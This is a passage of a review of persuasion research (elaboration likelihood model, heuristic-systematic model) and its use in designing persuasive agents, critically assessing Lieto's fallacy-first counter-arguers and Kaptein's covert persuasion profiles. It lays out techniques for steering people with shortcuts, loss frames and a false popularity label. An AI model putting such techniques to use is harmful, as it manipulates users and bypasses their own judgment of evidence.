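(0.64 + 0.61)/2 − (−0.38 − 0.58)/2 = 0.63 + 0.48 ≈ 1.1

The same calculation gives about 0.3 for the exam ten years away. The Carnegie Commission's advantage over the high school class instead grew from about 0.1 for next year's exam to 0.7 for the distant one.

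With the nearer date, the effect of the arguments roughly tripled, while the effect of the source almost disappeared. If the nearer date had simply made students pay more attention to everything, the source should have mattered more too. If it had made them harder to impress, both the source and the arguments should have mattered less. The statistics also probably didn't persuade students merely by sounding impressive, since that should have worked at least as well on students with little reason to think.

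The evidence has some weak points. The change in the effect of the source only just reached statistical significance. Only the two groups that heard strong arguments about next year's exam were significantly more favourable than the students who heard nothing. The Carnegie Commission's advantage when the exam was ten years away may therefore come partly from students dismissing a report by schoolchildren.

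The students' ratings of the author show how hard it is to separate a source from its arguments. Students judged the author's expertise more by the arguments they heard than by who had supposedly written them. On an 11-point scale, the Carnegie name raised the author's rated qualifications from 5.7 to 6.8, while strong arguments raised them from 4.9 to 7.6.

Petty and colleagues also asked students to list the arguments they remembered. Students for whom the exam was far off remembered about as many as the others, and the number they remembered was almost unrelated to how much they agreed. Quizzing users on what an agent has told them would therefore show whether they had absorbed the information, but not whether they had evaluated it.

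Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found the same pattern with a magazine advertisement. Argument quality mattered more to students who were involved with the product, while less involved students responded more to whether the endorsers were sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. However, a dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, says tests of whether personal stakes make people weigh messages impartially have produced "somewhat unstable results". It explains this by proposing that personal stakes have this effect only when people have few existing ideas about the topic.

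### Chaiken's model and the number of arguments

*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) had already proposed a similar theory, now known as the heuristic-systematic model. People using systematic processing examine the arguments, while people using heuristic processing apply a simple rule from experience, such as "experts are usually right" or "I generally agree with people I like". The rule saves effort but is less reliable, so Chaiken expected people to examine the arguments when being right matters more to them than saving effort. Heuristic processing is narrower than the peripheral route, which also includes liking something merely because it comes with a pleasant feeling.

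In Chaiken's first experiment, students read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or insulted undergraduates. He then gave either two or six arguments for a proposal, such as switching from two terms a year to three. Students who expected to discuss the proposal later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the administrator's likeability made little difference. Students who expected to discuss something else were more persuaded when he was likeable. However, the differences between the two groups were not statistically significant.

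A second experiment, with 80 students, gave stronger support. When the proposal wouldn't affect the students, a likeable speaker with one argument moved their opinions by 4.7 points on a 15-point scale, while an unlikeable speaker with five arguments moved them by 2.2. When the proposal would affect them, the unlikeable speaker moved them slightly more, by 3.7 points compared with 2.8, though that gap could easily be chance.

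Chaiken also tested whether opinions last longer when people have examined the arguments. About ten days after the first experiment, a caller who claimed to be running a campus survey asked the students for their opinions again. The students who had expected a discussion had changed little since the first session. Among the others, the shift that the likeable administrator had produced shrank from 2.6 points to 1.7. This fits the theory, though ten days is a short time and most of the shift remained even in the second group.

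Petty and colleagues pointed out a flaw in the design. A student can notice that a message contains six arguments instead of two without thinking about any of them, and may side with the position that has more arguments. The number of arguments can then act as a cue, just as a likeable speaker can. The exam experiment therefore used eight arguments in both versions and varied only their quality.

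Chaiken's figures give this objection limited support. Six arguments were more persuasive than two by about 1.7 points among students who expected a discussion and by 0.8 points among the rest. If students had only been counting arguments, we would expect the less involved ones to respond to the number at least as strongly. Still, the success of a long message is not enough to infer careful thought. Petty and Cacioppo describe an imaginary cigarette advertisement that lists 20 reasons to prefer the brand. An older smoker may study what the list says about tar, while a teenager who doesn't smoke may briefly think better of the brand just because the list is long.

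### Using both at once

In the heuristic-systematic model, people can apply a rule of thumb and examine the arguments at the same time. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) highlights this as a difference from the ELM. The man with high blood pressure might read the trial results closely and also trust them more because a famous hospital ran the trial.

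The two models differ less than they seem to, because Petty and Cacioppo say only that cues become relatively less important as people examine the arguments more closely. Cues and arguments can still both have an influence. The models do differ on whether more scrutiny has to reduce the influence of the hospital's name. Chaiken found some evidence that it doesn't have to. Students who thought the administrator was more expert changed their opinions more, and this correlation was nearly as strong among students who expected a discussion (0.25) as among the others (0.29). But students may have thought he was expert because he had convinced them.

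For someone testing an agent, this means that an effect of the source doesn't prove that users ignored the arguments.

### A failed replication and a partial repair

Researchers have also used argument quality to study differences between people. In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris gave strong or weak arguments for a comprehensive exam to students who had scored in the top or bottom third on need for cognition. Both groups rated the strong arguments higher, but the difference was much larger in the top third. If this is right, an agent could use a questionnaire to identify which users will notice the quality of its arguments.

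Many Labs 3, a project that reran several well-known psychology experiments, tested the finding on 2,365 people at 20 sites. People again rated the strong arguments as better, but need for cognition had no detectable effect on how well they told strong arguments from weak ones. This held at every site. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed".

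The replication differed from the original in ways that could have hidden a real effect. It used a six-item questionnaire that measured need for cognition less reliably than the full version. The gap between strong and weak arguments was also far smaller, so there was less for careful readers to notice. The Many Labs team replied that with so many participants, a less reliable questionnaire should have weakened the effect without removing it. Need for cognition also didn't play a stronger role at the sites where strong and weak arguments differed most in their impact, and if anything it played a weaker one.

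In 2016, Petty and Cacioppo set out possible limitations of the replication. Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu tested some of these experimentally in 2017. They found the original effect with a revised procedure but not with the Many Labs team's procedure, which suggested that the team's procedure had caused the replication to fail.

*Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) repeated that comparison with 1,219 people in nine places. With the revised procedure, need for cognition did make a difference, but it accounted for only about 2% of the variation that other factors left unexplained, compared with 17% in the 1983 study. The 1983 figure would be inflated anyway, because leaving out the middle third of students exaggerates differences. However, the revised procedure didn't do significantly better than the Many Labs one.

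The link between need for cognition and argument quality probably exists, but it is much weaker than the 1983 study suggested. The proposed explanation for the failed replication is still unproven, though a non-significant difference between the two procedures doesn't show that they work equally well. Ebersole and colleagues recommend using the revised procedure with large samples. Wegener and Fabrigar (2018), in *Holding replication studies to mainstream standards of evidence*, argue more generally that people who run replications should test competing explanations for their results, as researchers who report new effects often have to. That is reasonable, and explanations of why a replication failed should meet the same standard.

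None of these replications retested the exam experiment, which varied how much the subject mattered to people instead of measuring a trait. But the dispute weakens the case for using a questionnaire to choose each person's message. If the effect is about 2%, this would be only slightly better than guessing for any one person.

### Why the routes are not the two systems

The peripheral route resembles System 1 and the central route resembles System 2, but Petty and Cacioppo do not treat them as equivalent. They accept that the central route takes deliberate, effortful thought, but deny that the peripheral route is automatic. Rose (2025), in *Dual Processing Models*, a chapter of a communication textbook, sets the routes and systems side by side in a table and acknowledges that the scholars behind the models would explain how they differ.

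They compare the two routes to two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One knows the material and weighs each option against it. The other hasn't studied, so he picks "b" because "c" was the answer to the last two questions. He is thinking deliberately, perhaps hard, but about how exams work rather than about the subject. Similarly, a listener may reason that a speaker who argues against his own interests must be honest. She has still followed the peripheral route, because she hasn't examined his arguments. The two routes therefore differ in what people think about as well as in how much they think.

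Effort is also an unreliable sign of careful thought because people can work hard at reading something without examining its arguments. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a text with distracting labels scattered through it. Readers would work harder to get through it but would probably examine its arguments less. A confusing app can similarly tire its users without making them more thoughtful.

Nor can a designer sort the parts of a message into cues and arguments in advance. The same feature can act as a shortcut, serve as evidence, or change how people examine everything else. Take the actor who has given up salt. The ELM suggests ways to tell these roles apart:

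| Role of the actor | What the man might think | What a tester should see |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | "If he does it, it must be sensible." | The actor helps most when the man is distracted, even if the trial was poor |
| Argument | "He had my condition, and cutting out salt helped him." | The actor helps most when the man is paying attention, and less if he never had high blood pressure |
| Reason to look closer | "If he took this seriously, I should read it." | The actor makes a good trial more persuasive and a poor one less so |
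| Bias on scrutiny | "I like him, so I hope this is right." | The man thinks hard but finds mainly favourable things to say, even about a poor trial |

A feature's role depends partly on the audience. In experiments that Petty and Cacioppo cite, Mark Snyder and Kenneth DeBono showed people advertisements for products such as a mint-flavoured coffee. One coffee advertisement sold the image of a cosy evening for two, and another described the flavour. People who cared a lot about how they came across to others would pay more for products with image advertisements, while people who cared less about this would pay more for products with descriptive ones. Both pairs of researchers think that both groups took the central route, since each group judged the product by what mattered to it.

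The same feature of a message can increase scrutiny in one situation and reduce it in another. Petty, Cacioppo and Martin Heesacker found that rhetorical questions made people think more about a message when the topic had little personal relevance. When the topic was highly relevant and people were already thinking about it, the questions interfered with their thinking. An agent that always asks "Have you considered the cost?" might therefore help a bored user think but distract an attentive one.

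### One route instead of two

The distinction between cues and arguments may not be worth keeping if the same information can be a cue for one person and an argument for another. Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson take roughly this position in their "unimodel" of persuasion, which resembles the single-rule account of judgment that Kruglanski later developed with Gigerenzer. Vonschallen and colleagues summarise the unimodel as saying that people treat both arguments and cues as evidence and draw conclusions from them in a single process, and that how far a message persuades people depends on their motivation and ability to evaluate that evidence.

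The unimodel can also explain the exam experiment. The students learned about the source in a sentence or so, while the arguments took up an entire recording. Someone with little interest in a distant exam could easily take in "Carnegie Commission" but might not follow eight arguments. On this reading, less motivated students relied on the evidence that took less effort, which happened to be about the source, without necessarily using a different kind of thinking.

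Researchers could test this by reversing the lengths, giving students a detailed account of the author's career followed by a single short argument. If length is what matters, the author's expertise should now have more influence on students who expect to take the exam, because only they will bother to read about the career. An ELM theorist could reply that these students were treating the author's record as an argument, which the theory allows. That reply makes the two theories hard to separate by experiment and the ELM harder to prove wrong.

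The choice between the ELM and the unimodel still affects how someone would design an agent. A designer who follows the ELM will ask whether users are responding to a cue or to the arguments. Under the unimodel, the designer will ask whether the most relevant evidence is also the easiest to take in. Shortening a strong argument may then do more good than removing a famous name attached to it.

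## A persuader that starts with shortcuts and ends with reasons

An agent can appeal to a famous name first and give a strong argument afterwards. Antonio Lieto, a computer scientist at the University of Turin, proposes this order in *On the Cognitive Parsimony of Paralogical Arguments* for "automatic counter-arguers", programs that argue with people who hold false beliefs, for example about vaccines. The program would open with techniques that he thinks engage System 1, to give System 2 time to start, and bring in scientific evidence later.

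Lieto contrasts this with a conversation he reproduces, in which ChatGPT answers objections to Covid-19 rules and vaccines with scientifically sound reasons from the start. He expects this to fail with committed sceptics and would rather use "their same weapons" first. He would limit his own method to ethically acceptable purposes, such as health advice.

Most of the techniques are fallacies, arguments that are logically invalid but seem plausible. Lieto doesn't consider fallacies irrational, because they often work as heuristics. If most people in an unfamiliar town eat at the same restaurant, that is a decent reason to try it, even though it doesn't prove the food is good. Schulze (2014) also tried to explain traditional fallacies with dual-process theories.

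### Five techniques and their wording

Lieto draws on three earlier studies, which tested five techniques between them:

| Technique | What it invites people to think | Wording or design in the studies |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to the majority | Most people like or believe this, so it must be good or true | "Our best seller"; "Most Popular news"; "As claimed by the vast majority of the population" |
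| Appeal to authority | A famous person says so, though the fame comes from another field | "the best adventure book ever", next to a photo of an economist or a racing driver |
| Visual emphasis | This stands out, so it must matter more | "book of the month" in large type; a yellow box around news stories |
| Audience agreement | This fits what I already like or believe | "Chosen for you" |
| Framing | The wording makes one side of the facts, here a possible loss, more striking | "Featured news only available until" a certain date; a warning about infecting family and friends |

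Some of these are fallacies only in certain uses. It is reasonable to quote a cardiologist on blood pressure, but not an economist on sea stories. Large type misleads when it draws attention to a discount and away from its conditions, but not when it makes a heading easier to find.

### The bookshop

In *Influencing the Others' Minds*, Lieto and Vernero (2014) surveyed 175 shopping websites and found best-seller labels or customer ratings on half of them. They then built a fictional online bookshop with ten invented seafaring novels, all at the same price, and asked 26 students and colleagues from their department to choose one. Seven people saw a plain alphabetical list. The other 19 saw a version that promoted four of the books, each with a different technique.

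Of those 19 people, five chose the "book of the month", three chose the book marked "Chosen for you", and one chose the book that the economist Mario Draghi supposedly recommended. Nobody chose the best seller. In total, nine of the 19 (47%) chose a promoted book, and Lieto later concluded from this that the techniques influenced users in almost half of the cases.

But four of the ten books were promoted, so people who ignored the promotions entirely would still have picked one of them about 40% of the time. That makes 7.6 people out of 19, and nine or more would do so by chance about one time in three. The failure of the best seller is just as uncertain. If the label made no difference, each person had a 9 in 10 chance of choosing another book, and the chance that all 19 did so is

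0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.14

or about one in seven.

More people chose the "book of the month" than the two or so one would expect, but it also had the best position, the top of the page. The "Chosen for you" book had a title similar to that of a classic the person had just said they preferred, so some people may simply have liked the title.

The best evidence that the promotions had some effect is what people said as they chose. Everyone who saw the plain list talked about the titles, while those who picked a promoted book mentioned the promotion. Some explained that the books all sounded alike, so they trusted what looked like the bookseller's recommendation. They seem to have used this heuristic on purpose.

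### The university news site

In *When Personalization Is Not an Option* (2019), Gena, Grillo, Lieto and colleagues describe two experiments on the University of Turin's online magazine, whose readers mostly work or study at the university. In the first experiment, three recommended stories appeared beside each article under one of three captions: "You could also be interested in", "Most Popular news", or "Similar-to-You Users who read this news also read".

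Over 16,134 visits, stories received an average of 20.2 clicks with the neutral caption, 20.5 with "Most Popular news" and 19.7 with the caption about similar users. None of these differences was statistically significant. The "Most Popular news" caption was untrue, because the researchers had chosen the least popular stories to avoid ones that readers would already have seen elsewhere. This choice separated the caption's effect from the appeal of popular stories, but some readers may not have believed the caption.

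The yellow box seemed to matter much more. With the neutral caption, stories in a box averaged 28.3 clicks and stories without one averaged 12.1. However, the 42 boxed stories were different from the 32 unboxed ones, which may explain part of the gap. A box also helps people notice a link, which isn't the same as persuading them the story is worth reading.

Lieto describes the second experiment as having 20,933 anonymous users, but that figure counts visits. Every recommended story now had a yellow box. The caption "This week's featured news" drew 1,349 clicks, while "Featured news only available until" the following Saturday drew 1,504, or 11% more. The difference was statistically significant, and Gena and colleagues attribute it to people's dislike of losing something.

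A simpler explanation is that the second caption gave readers a deadline. Someone who had meant to come back next week now had a good reason to click immediately. A better test of framing would include the deadline in both captions, perhaps as "available until Saturday" and "gone after Saturday".

### The storytelling robot

The study closest to Lieto's purpose is *A Storytelling Robot Managing Persuasive and Ethical Stances via ACT-R* (Augello, Città and colleagues, 2021). ACT-R is a software framework that imitates human memory and decision-making. Pandemic restrictions kept visitors out of the laboratory, so 63 Italian volunteers talked to a simulated robot on a screen. It asked what they knew about COVID-19 rules and whether they would wear a mask and get vaccinated. If someone was unwilling, the robot randomly picked an appeal to the majority, an appeal to authority or a loss frame.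 In the loss frame for masks, the robot warned that going without one raises the risk of infection by 80% and that "you may infect your family and friends with dramatic consequences".

Only four people objected to masks and seven to vaccines, so at most 11 of the 63 heard any of these techniques. After the conversation, they rated how much they agreed with several statements, including those the robot had used. Objectors agreed more with a loss frame or an appeal to authority if the robot had used it on them than if it hadn't, but they agreed less with the appeal to the majority if the robot had used it. One or two people could have produced this pattern, and Augello and colleagues say the numbers don't support definite conclusions.

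The robot also asked everyone to imagine being allergic to mask material. In some randomly chosen conversations, it then acknowledged the problem and suggested keeping a distance and washing hands instead. People who talked to this "open-minded" version gave an average rating above 7.5 out of 10 when asked whether the story had helped them reconsider their views. But most of them had accepted the rules from the start, so it isn't clear what they reconsidered.

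Augello and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts alone don't seem enough to change people's attitudes, and suggest combining them with stories and an open-minded manner. Lieto describes the techniques as insufficient for *long-lasting* change. That may well be true, but the study didn't test it, because people filled in the questionnaire straight after the conversation and nobody contacted them later.

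### Why appeals to the majority failed

Appeals to the majority failed in all three studies, and Lieto infers that they don't work when technology delivers them. Only the news site study provides solid evidence, since chance could explain the results from the bookshop and the robot.

Lieto also cites four other works as agreeing with him, but Gena and colleagues had listed three of them as evidence against their own finding. In one of the three, Zhu and Huberman asked people to choose between pairs of items, and many switched to the more popular item when they learned what others had chosen. It would be safer to conclude only that calling a news story popular doesn't make university staff click on it. Gena and colleagues suggest that educated readers like to see themselves as independent thinkers, that a bad choice of story has little consequence for them, and that people have learned to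 ignore such labels.

Shortcuts probably don't fail simply because they come from a machine. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans, though it averaged over many kinds of message. People may just find appeals to the majority easy to spot as fallacies. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, gave 505 Americans a short introduction to fallacies and asked them to rate how logical various online comments were. Participants gave appeals to the majority some of the lowest ratings of any fallacy.

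Ratings of the comments' logic also depended on who was said to have written them. On a five-point scale, comments containing fallacies averaged 3.35 when labeled as written by a human, 2.53 when labeled as written by an AI, and 2.40 without a label. People can still act on an argument they consider weak, but an agent that is labeled as an AI may find it harder than a human would to persuade people with a bad argument.

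### Lieto's argument, premise by premise

Lieto's case for the two-step method comes to this:

1. Shortcuts influenced what people chose or accepted in the three studies.
2. They did so by engaging System 1.
3. Evidence alone cannot persuade committed sceptics.
4. Opening with shortcuts gives System 2 time to start, and evidence can then persuade.
5. So an agent that argues with committed sceptics should open with shortcuts and move on to evidence.

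The studies give the first premise some support, mainly for visual emphasis and the deadline, but none measured what kind of processing people used. Lieto brings in System 1 by equating it with the peripheral route of the ELM, an equivalence that Petty and Cacioppo reject. He says that his account is a hypothesis and not a proof.

Gena and colleagues offer one piece of indirect evidence that the captions worked automatically. Only 37% of the 461 people who answered a survey on the site remembered seeing the recommendations. But the survey doesn't show whether the others had ever clicked on a recommendation, and many may never have looked at them.

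There is better evidence about how people process fallacies in general, and it doesn't fit Lieto's account well. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri (2022), in *Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy?*, asked 58 Finns to judge arguments by moving a mouse from the bottom of the screen to a button marked "Strong" or "Weak". Halfway through, the researchers told some people to rely on first impressions and others to reason carefully.

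If fallacies appeal to fast thinking, people relying on first impressions should accept more of them. These people answered in about a third less time than before, but their error rate rose by only three percentage points, which was not significantly different from the change in the careful group. People who rejected a fallacy should also have moved the cursor towards "Strong" first. But the cursor strayed further towards the other button when people answered wrongly than when they answered correctly, as if they partly knew the right answer.

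Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri interpret this as quick recognition of weak arguments, much like the correct first answers that Bago and De Neys found in logic problems. They caution that their participants made few errors overall, which leaves little room for either instruction to make a difference. People asked to judge an argument may also be more alert than someone choosing a book.

The idea that shortcuts give System 2 time to start is the least developed part of the argument. If both kinds of thinking start together, as Epstein and Sloman proposed, System 2 doesn't need that time. If System 2 starts only when something seems wrong, a smooth and agreeable opening might make it less likely to start. If only time matters, an opening without shortcuts, such as a few sentences about the weather, should work just as well.

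The shortcut could even make the evidence harder to judge. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) had language models add emotional wording to fallacies while keeping their logic the same. One original argument was that more and more people keep ferrets, so ferrets must make wonderful pets. A model added an invitation to imagine the joy of watching them play. People's scores for identifying the type of fallacy fell by 14.5% with the emotional versions, though they found these only slightly more convincing. If the effect lasts into the next part of the conversation, an emotional opening would prepare people poorly for weighing evidence.

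The ELM supports Lieto's proposal better than his own argument about time does, because it allows for cues that lead people to examine the arguments. A familiar face might persuade a sceptic to read something he would otherwise ignore. Lieto also cites research in which repeated exposure to other viewpoints made people's opinions less extreme, but showing people other viewpoints is different from presenting a fallacy and then evidence.

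No study tested the order he recommends. In the example conversation that Augello and colleagues publish, the robot uses the opposite order, starting with information about masks and turning to a loss frame only when the user remains unwilling.

### Whether evidence can move a committed sceptic

Lieto writes that rational arguments have "no chance" with people who are highly polarised or who doubt well-established science. If he is wrong, an honest agent could skip the shortcuts. His studies can't settle this, because none of them compared shortcuts with evidence, and even strong proof that shortcuts work wouldn't show that evidence fails. He reproduces ChatGPT's scientific answers but doesn't report how any sceptic reacted to them.

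The premise does have some support, since Wood and colleagues found that well-informed people tend to resist a message they disagree with. But a chatbot, unlike a written message, can reply when a reader objects, and in later trials chatbots that argued from evidence reduced belief in conspiracy theories among people who held them. "No chance" is therefore too strong. Lieto could still defend the weaker claim that evidence persuades more sceptics when a shortcut comes first.

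### A two-step conversation and how to test it

Suppose the man with high blood pressure is convinced that warnings about salt are a fad. A two-step chatbot might begin by mentioning that an actor he admires has given up salt and doesn't miss it. The man replies that his own father salted everything and lived to 92. The chatbot then turns to evidence, explaining that one long life can't show that salt is harmless, since nobody knows how the father would have fared without it. A trial, however, can compare people who cut down with people who didn't. The chatbot describes one such trial and asks whether the man sees any problem with it.

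The chatbot has undermined its own opening, because one actor's diet proves no more about salt than one man's long life does. The man may notice and trust the chatbot less, including what it says about the trial. If he doesn't notice, he probably isn't thinking very carefully about evidence, which the second step was supposed to make him do. Augello and colleagues also warn that people who feel pushed sometimes do the opposite of what a persuader wants.

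An experiment could settle whether the opening helps. Researchers would recruit people who firmly reject the advice about salt and assign them at random to one of five conversations of similar length, except for the one that goes straight to the trial:

| Conversation | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| Actor, then trial | Whether Lieto's order works |
| Small talk, then trial | Whether the actor does more than pass the time |
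| Trial straight away | Whether a delay helps at all |
| Trial, then actor | Whether the order matters |
| Actor, then small talk | Whether the trial adds anything |

The experiment would need far more sceptics than the robot reached. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups requires about 16/*d*² people in each. A small difference of 0.2 would require 16/0.04 = 400 people per group, or 2,000 across all five groups. The researchers should ask about beliefs again some months later and check how much salt people eat.

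To learn whether the actor changes how people think, the researchers should also describe a good trial to some people and a poor one to others. After small talk, for example, the good trial might shift opinions by 6 points and the poor one by 4. If the shifts after the actor are 9 and 7, the gap is still 2 points, so the actor has made people easier to persuade but no better at telling a good trial from a poor one. Shifts of 9 and 3, a gap of 6, would support Lieto's idea that a shortcut can lead people into careful thought. Comparing these gaps reliably would take even more people than comparing the average shifts.

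## Agents that learn which appeals work on each person

Calling a news story popular did not measurably change the average number of clicks on the Turin news site. But opposite responses can cancel out in an average, if some readers seek out popular stories and others avoid them. Maurits Kaptein, then at Eindhoven University of Technology, and colleagues therefore built systems that record how each person responds to different appeals and use that record to choose the next message. They call the record a persuasion profile.

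### Six shortcuts and a record of responses

The appeals come from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who grouped techniques of influence under six principles. An agent advising the man with high blood pressure could use any of them:

| Principle | What people tend to do | What the agent might say |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Return favours | "I've found you a week of low-salt recipes. Will you try one tonight?" |
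| Scarcity | Value what is hard to get | "The low-salt cookery course has three places left." |
| Authority | Follow experts | "Heart specialists recommend cutting down." |
| Commitment | Stick to what they have said | "On Monday you said you'd stop salting your eggs." |
| Consensus | Do what others do | "Most people on this programme have cut down." |
| Liking | Agree with people they like | "Your friend Anna thinks you should try it." |

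Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, connect these principles with the peripheral route of the ELM. They add that even scarcity can be a useful guide, since a product may be almost sold out because many customers found it worth buying.

All six principles concern how an agent makes a request, so a designer can vary the appeal without changing the request. The agent has to recognise returning users, make the same request in several ways and observe whether each one works. Kaptein and van Halteren imagine a screen with messages urging visitors to use a building's revolving door, which keeps the heat in, instead of the sliding door next to it. A camera recognises each visitor and records which door they use. Visitors don't fill in a questionnaire and need not know that the system is learning about them.

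### How the system updates a profile

A new user has no record, and after two or three messages the record is mostly luck. The system therefore combines the person's own responses with a starting estimate, which can come from other people. If μ is the starting estimate of how often an appeal works, n is the number of times the person has received it and k is the number of successes, the new estimate is

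(k + Mμ) / (n + M)

M is the weight of the starting estimate, measured in messages. It depends on how uncertain that estimate is, expressed as a variance σ²:

M = μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1

For a trial of email reminders, Kaptein and van Halteren set σ² at 0.1, and μ at 0.52 for authority and 0.50 for consensus. That makes M about 0.25/0.1 − 1 = 1.5, so two real responses outweigh the starting estimate.

Suppose a woman has received four authority emails and done what they asked once. She has also received three consensus emails and complied twice.

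Authority: (1 + 1.5 × 0.52)/(4 + 1.5) = 1.78/5.5 ≈ 0.32
Consensus: (2 + 1.5 × 0.50)/(3 + 1.5) = 2.75/4.5 ≈ 0.61

Her raw success rates are 25% and 67%, so the rule has pulled both towards the starting estimates. To choose the next email, the system draws a random success rate for each appeal from the range that her responses make plausible, and sends the appeal with the higher draw. It would choose consensus about five times in six and otherwise try authority again, because seven messages are too few to justify sending her only consensus emails. If she ignores the next consensus email, the estimate for consensus falls to 2.75/5.5 = 0.50, and the system chooses authority more often.

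The formula estimates how often she complies *after* an appeal, not how often she complies *because of* it. If she would have complied anyway, every appeal will look successful. To account for this, the system also has to send her some plain reminders, which it could do in the email trial.

### Reminders for 1,129 people

The trial involved a commercial fitness service whose users wore an activity monitor and uploaded their data by connecting it to a computer. Anyone who hadn't done so for three days received an email reminder, and another after six days. Kaptein and van Halteren counted a reminder as successful if the person uploaded data within 24 hours of opening it. They randomly assigned new users to four kinds of reminder and analysed the 1,129 who received at least three. One authority version began "Experienced coaches recommend frequent uploads of your activity data", while a consensus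 version mentioned the thousands of other people taking part.

| Reminder | Successful reminders | Users who dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 28.5% | 25.1% |
| Always authority | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| Random mix | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Chosen by profile | 26.3% | 18.9% |

The plain reminder had the highest success rate, though the groups did not differ significantly. Kaptein and van Halteren base their argument on how success changed as people received more reminders. The odds of an upload fell with each further reminder, about 4% faster for the plain and authority emails than for those chosen by profile. The profile's advantage over the random mix was smaller and could be chance (p = 0.13). The differences in dropout could also be chance (p = 0.15 for all four groups together). If those differences are real, most of the effect seems to come from varying the message, since dropout was almost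 as low with the random mix as with the profile.

Asking people in advance which message would motivate them did not help predict which would work. In a pretest with 80 people, the authority messages scored highest, at 4.21 out of 7 compared with 3.46 for the plain reminder, yet they had the lowest success rate in the trial. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar gap in recent studies of charity appeals by language models, where changing the agent's emotional language or apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently affect their donations.

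### Matched and mismatched text messages

A profile can also start from a questionnaire. Kaptein, De Ruyter and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive systems*, developed one with 215 people to measure how susceptible someone is to each principle. They then sent text messages to 73 people who were trying to snack less. Messages that matched a person's scores reduced snacking more than random or deliberately mismatched messages did.

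Mayer, Thiesse and Fleisch (2014), in *Persuasive Messages*, reanalysed data from the same project and came to a different conclusion. People had kept an online diary of their snacks for two weeks and received a daily text in the second. Mayer and colleagues kept only the 55 people with at least two diary entries in each week, and allowed for the fact that some people snack more than others to begin with. They estimated the number of unhealthy snacks per day as follows:

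| Texts in week 2 | People | Week 1 | Week 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 21 | 1.10 | 0.65 | −40% |
| Random | 18 | 1.14 | 0.47 | −59% |
| Mismatched | 16 | 1.21 | 1.27 | +5% |

Matched and random texts both worked significantly better than mismatched ones. Mayer and colleagues conclude that the two are equally effective, but the study was too small to show that. The data are compatible with matched texts preventing 0.2 more snacks a day than random ones, or 0.7 fewer. They say random texts did well because people get bored when every message uses the same principle. A fairer test of matching would rotate between each person's two best principles.

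The 5% rise after mismatched texts could easily be due to chance. It is also hard to interpret, because no group kept a diary in the second week without receiving texts. The mismatched texts may have had no effect or, if keeping a diary makes people snack less, they may have cancelled out that benefit.

*Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion* (Kaptein and Eckles, 2012) provides better evidence of harm. In the first experiment, 179 students rated science fiction novels, each shown with a reason for its selection, such as "Over a million copies sold!" Consensus appeals raised ratings on average, but the estimated effect was negative for 41% of the students. Many of these estimates were too uncertain to be informative, but the effect was significantly negative for 23 students, whereas chance alone would produce four or five such cases. In a second experiment, 70 students rated books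 in three weekly sessions, and the differences between people largely persisted, so passing moods don't explain them.

### Online shops

The clearest successes for learned profiles come from selling. *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting* (Kaptein, 2011) reported higher revenue from a web shop that used profiles than from a version that didn't adapt. *Automated adaptive selling* (Kaptein, McFarland and Parvinen) then described field experiments at three online retailers. According to ESSEC Knowledge's *Selling in the digital age*, the first two, which sold bath products and lingerie, put labels such as "best seller" or "limited availability" above their products. The third, a flash-sale site, used appeals in several places on the page. Random appeals drew more clicks than no appeals, and appeals chosen by profile drew even more.

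Here, learning which appeals work on each person did beat varying the appeals, but only in producing clicks, which take a shopper almost no effort. Lasting changes are harder to produce. *Evaluation of computer-tailored motivational messaging in a health promotion context* (2019) reports a randomised trial in which adapting the messages improved people's attitudes to them but did not necessarily change longer-term behaviour.

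A designer also cannot avoid choosing among appeals by using several at once. Kaptein and Duplinsky (2013) found that combining authority with consensus did not make messages more effective, and in an online advertising campaign a single appeal worked better than a combination.

### An agent that models beliefs and values

A persuasion profile records that an appeal worked, without any account of why. Lyu and Terada, in *Personalized Persuasion in Human-AI Dialogue*, a work in progress presented in 2026, give a language-model agent a model of what each person believes and cares about. It draws on multi-attribute utility theory, in which the value of an option depends on its features:

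V = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

Each w is how much the person cares about a feature, and each b is how well she thinks the option does on it. A woman considering a self-driving car might give safety a weight of 0.7 and free time on the road a weight of 0.3. If she rates the car 4 out of 10 for safety and 8 for free time, its value to her is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2. Raising her safety rating by one point would add 0.7, while raising her free-time rating by one point would add only 0.3. The agent should therefore talk about safety, unless her view of it is much harder to change. Terada, Noma and Hattori (2025) had already proposed tailoring messages to such beliefs instead of to age, sex or broad personality traits, in *Personalized Persuasion by Shaping Beliefs About the Multidimensional Features of Objects*.

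Lyu and Terada combine this model with the ELM, so that the agent also adjusts the balance between reasoned and emotional appeals. In their experiment, 140 people discussed fully autonomous vehicles with an agent that used one of three strategies:

| Strategy | Rational beliefs about the vehicles | Desire to experience them |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Improved | Improved |
| Neutral | Improved | No improvement |
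| Negative | No effect | No effect |

The result suggests that a positive approach can produce desire as well as belief. It doesn't show that personalization helped, which would require comparing the agent with one that gave everybody the same arguments. It also doesn't show which route people took, since cues and arguments can each affect both beliefs and desires.

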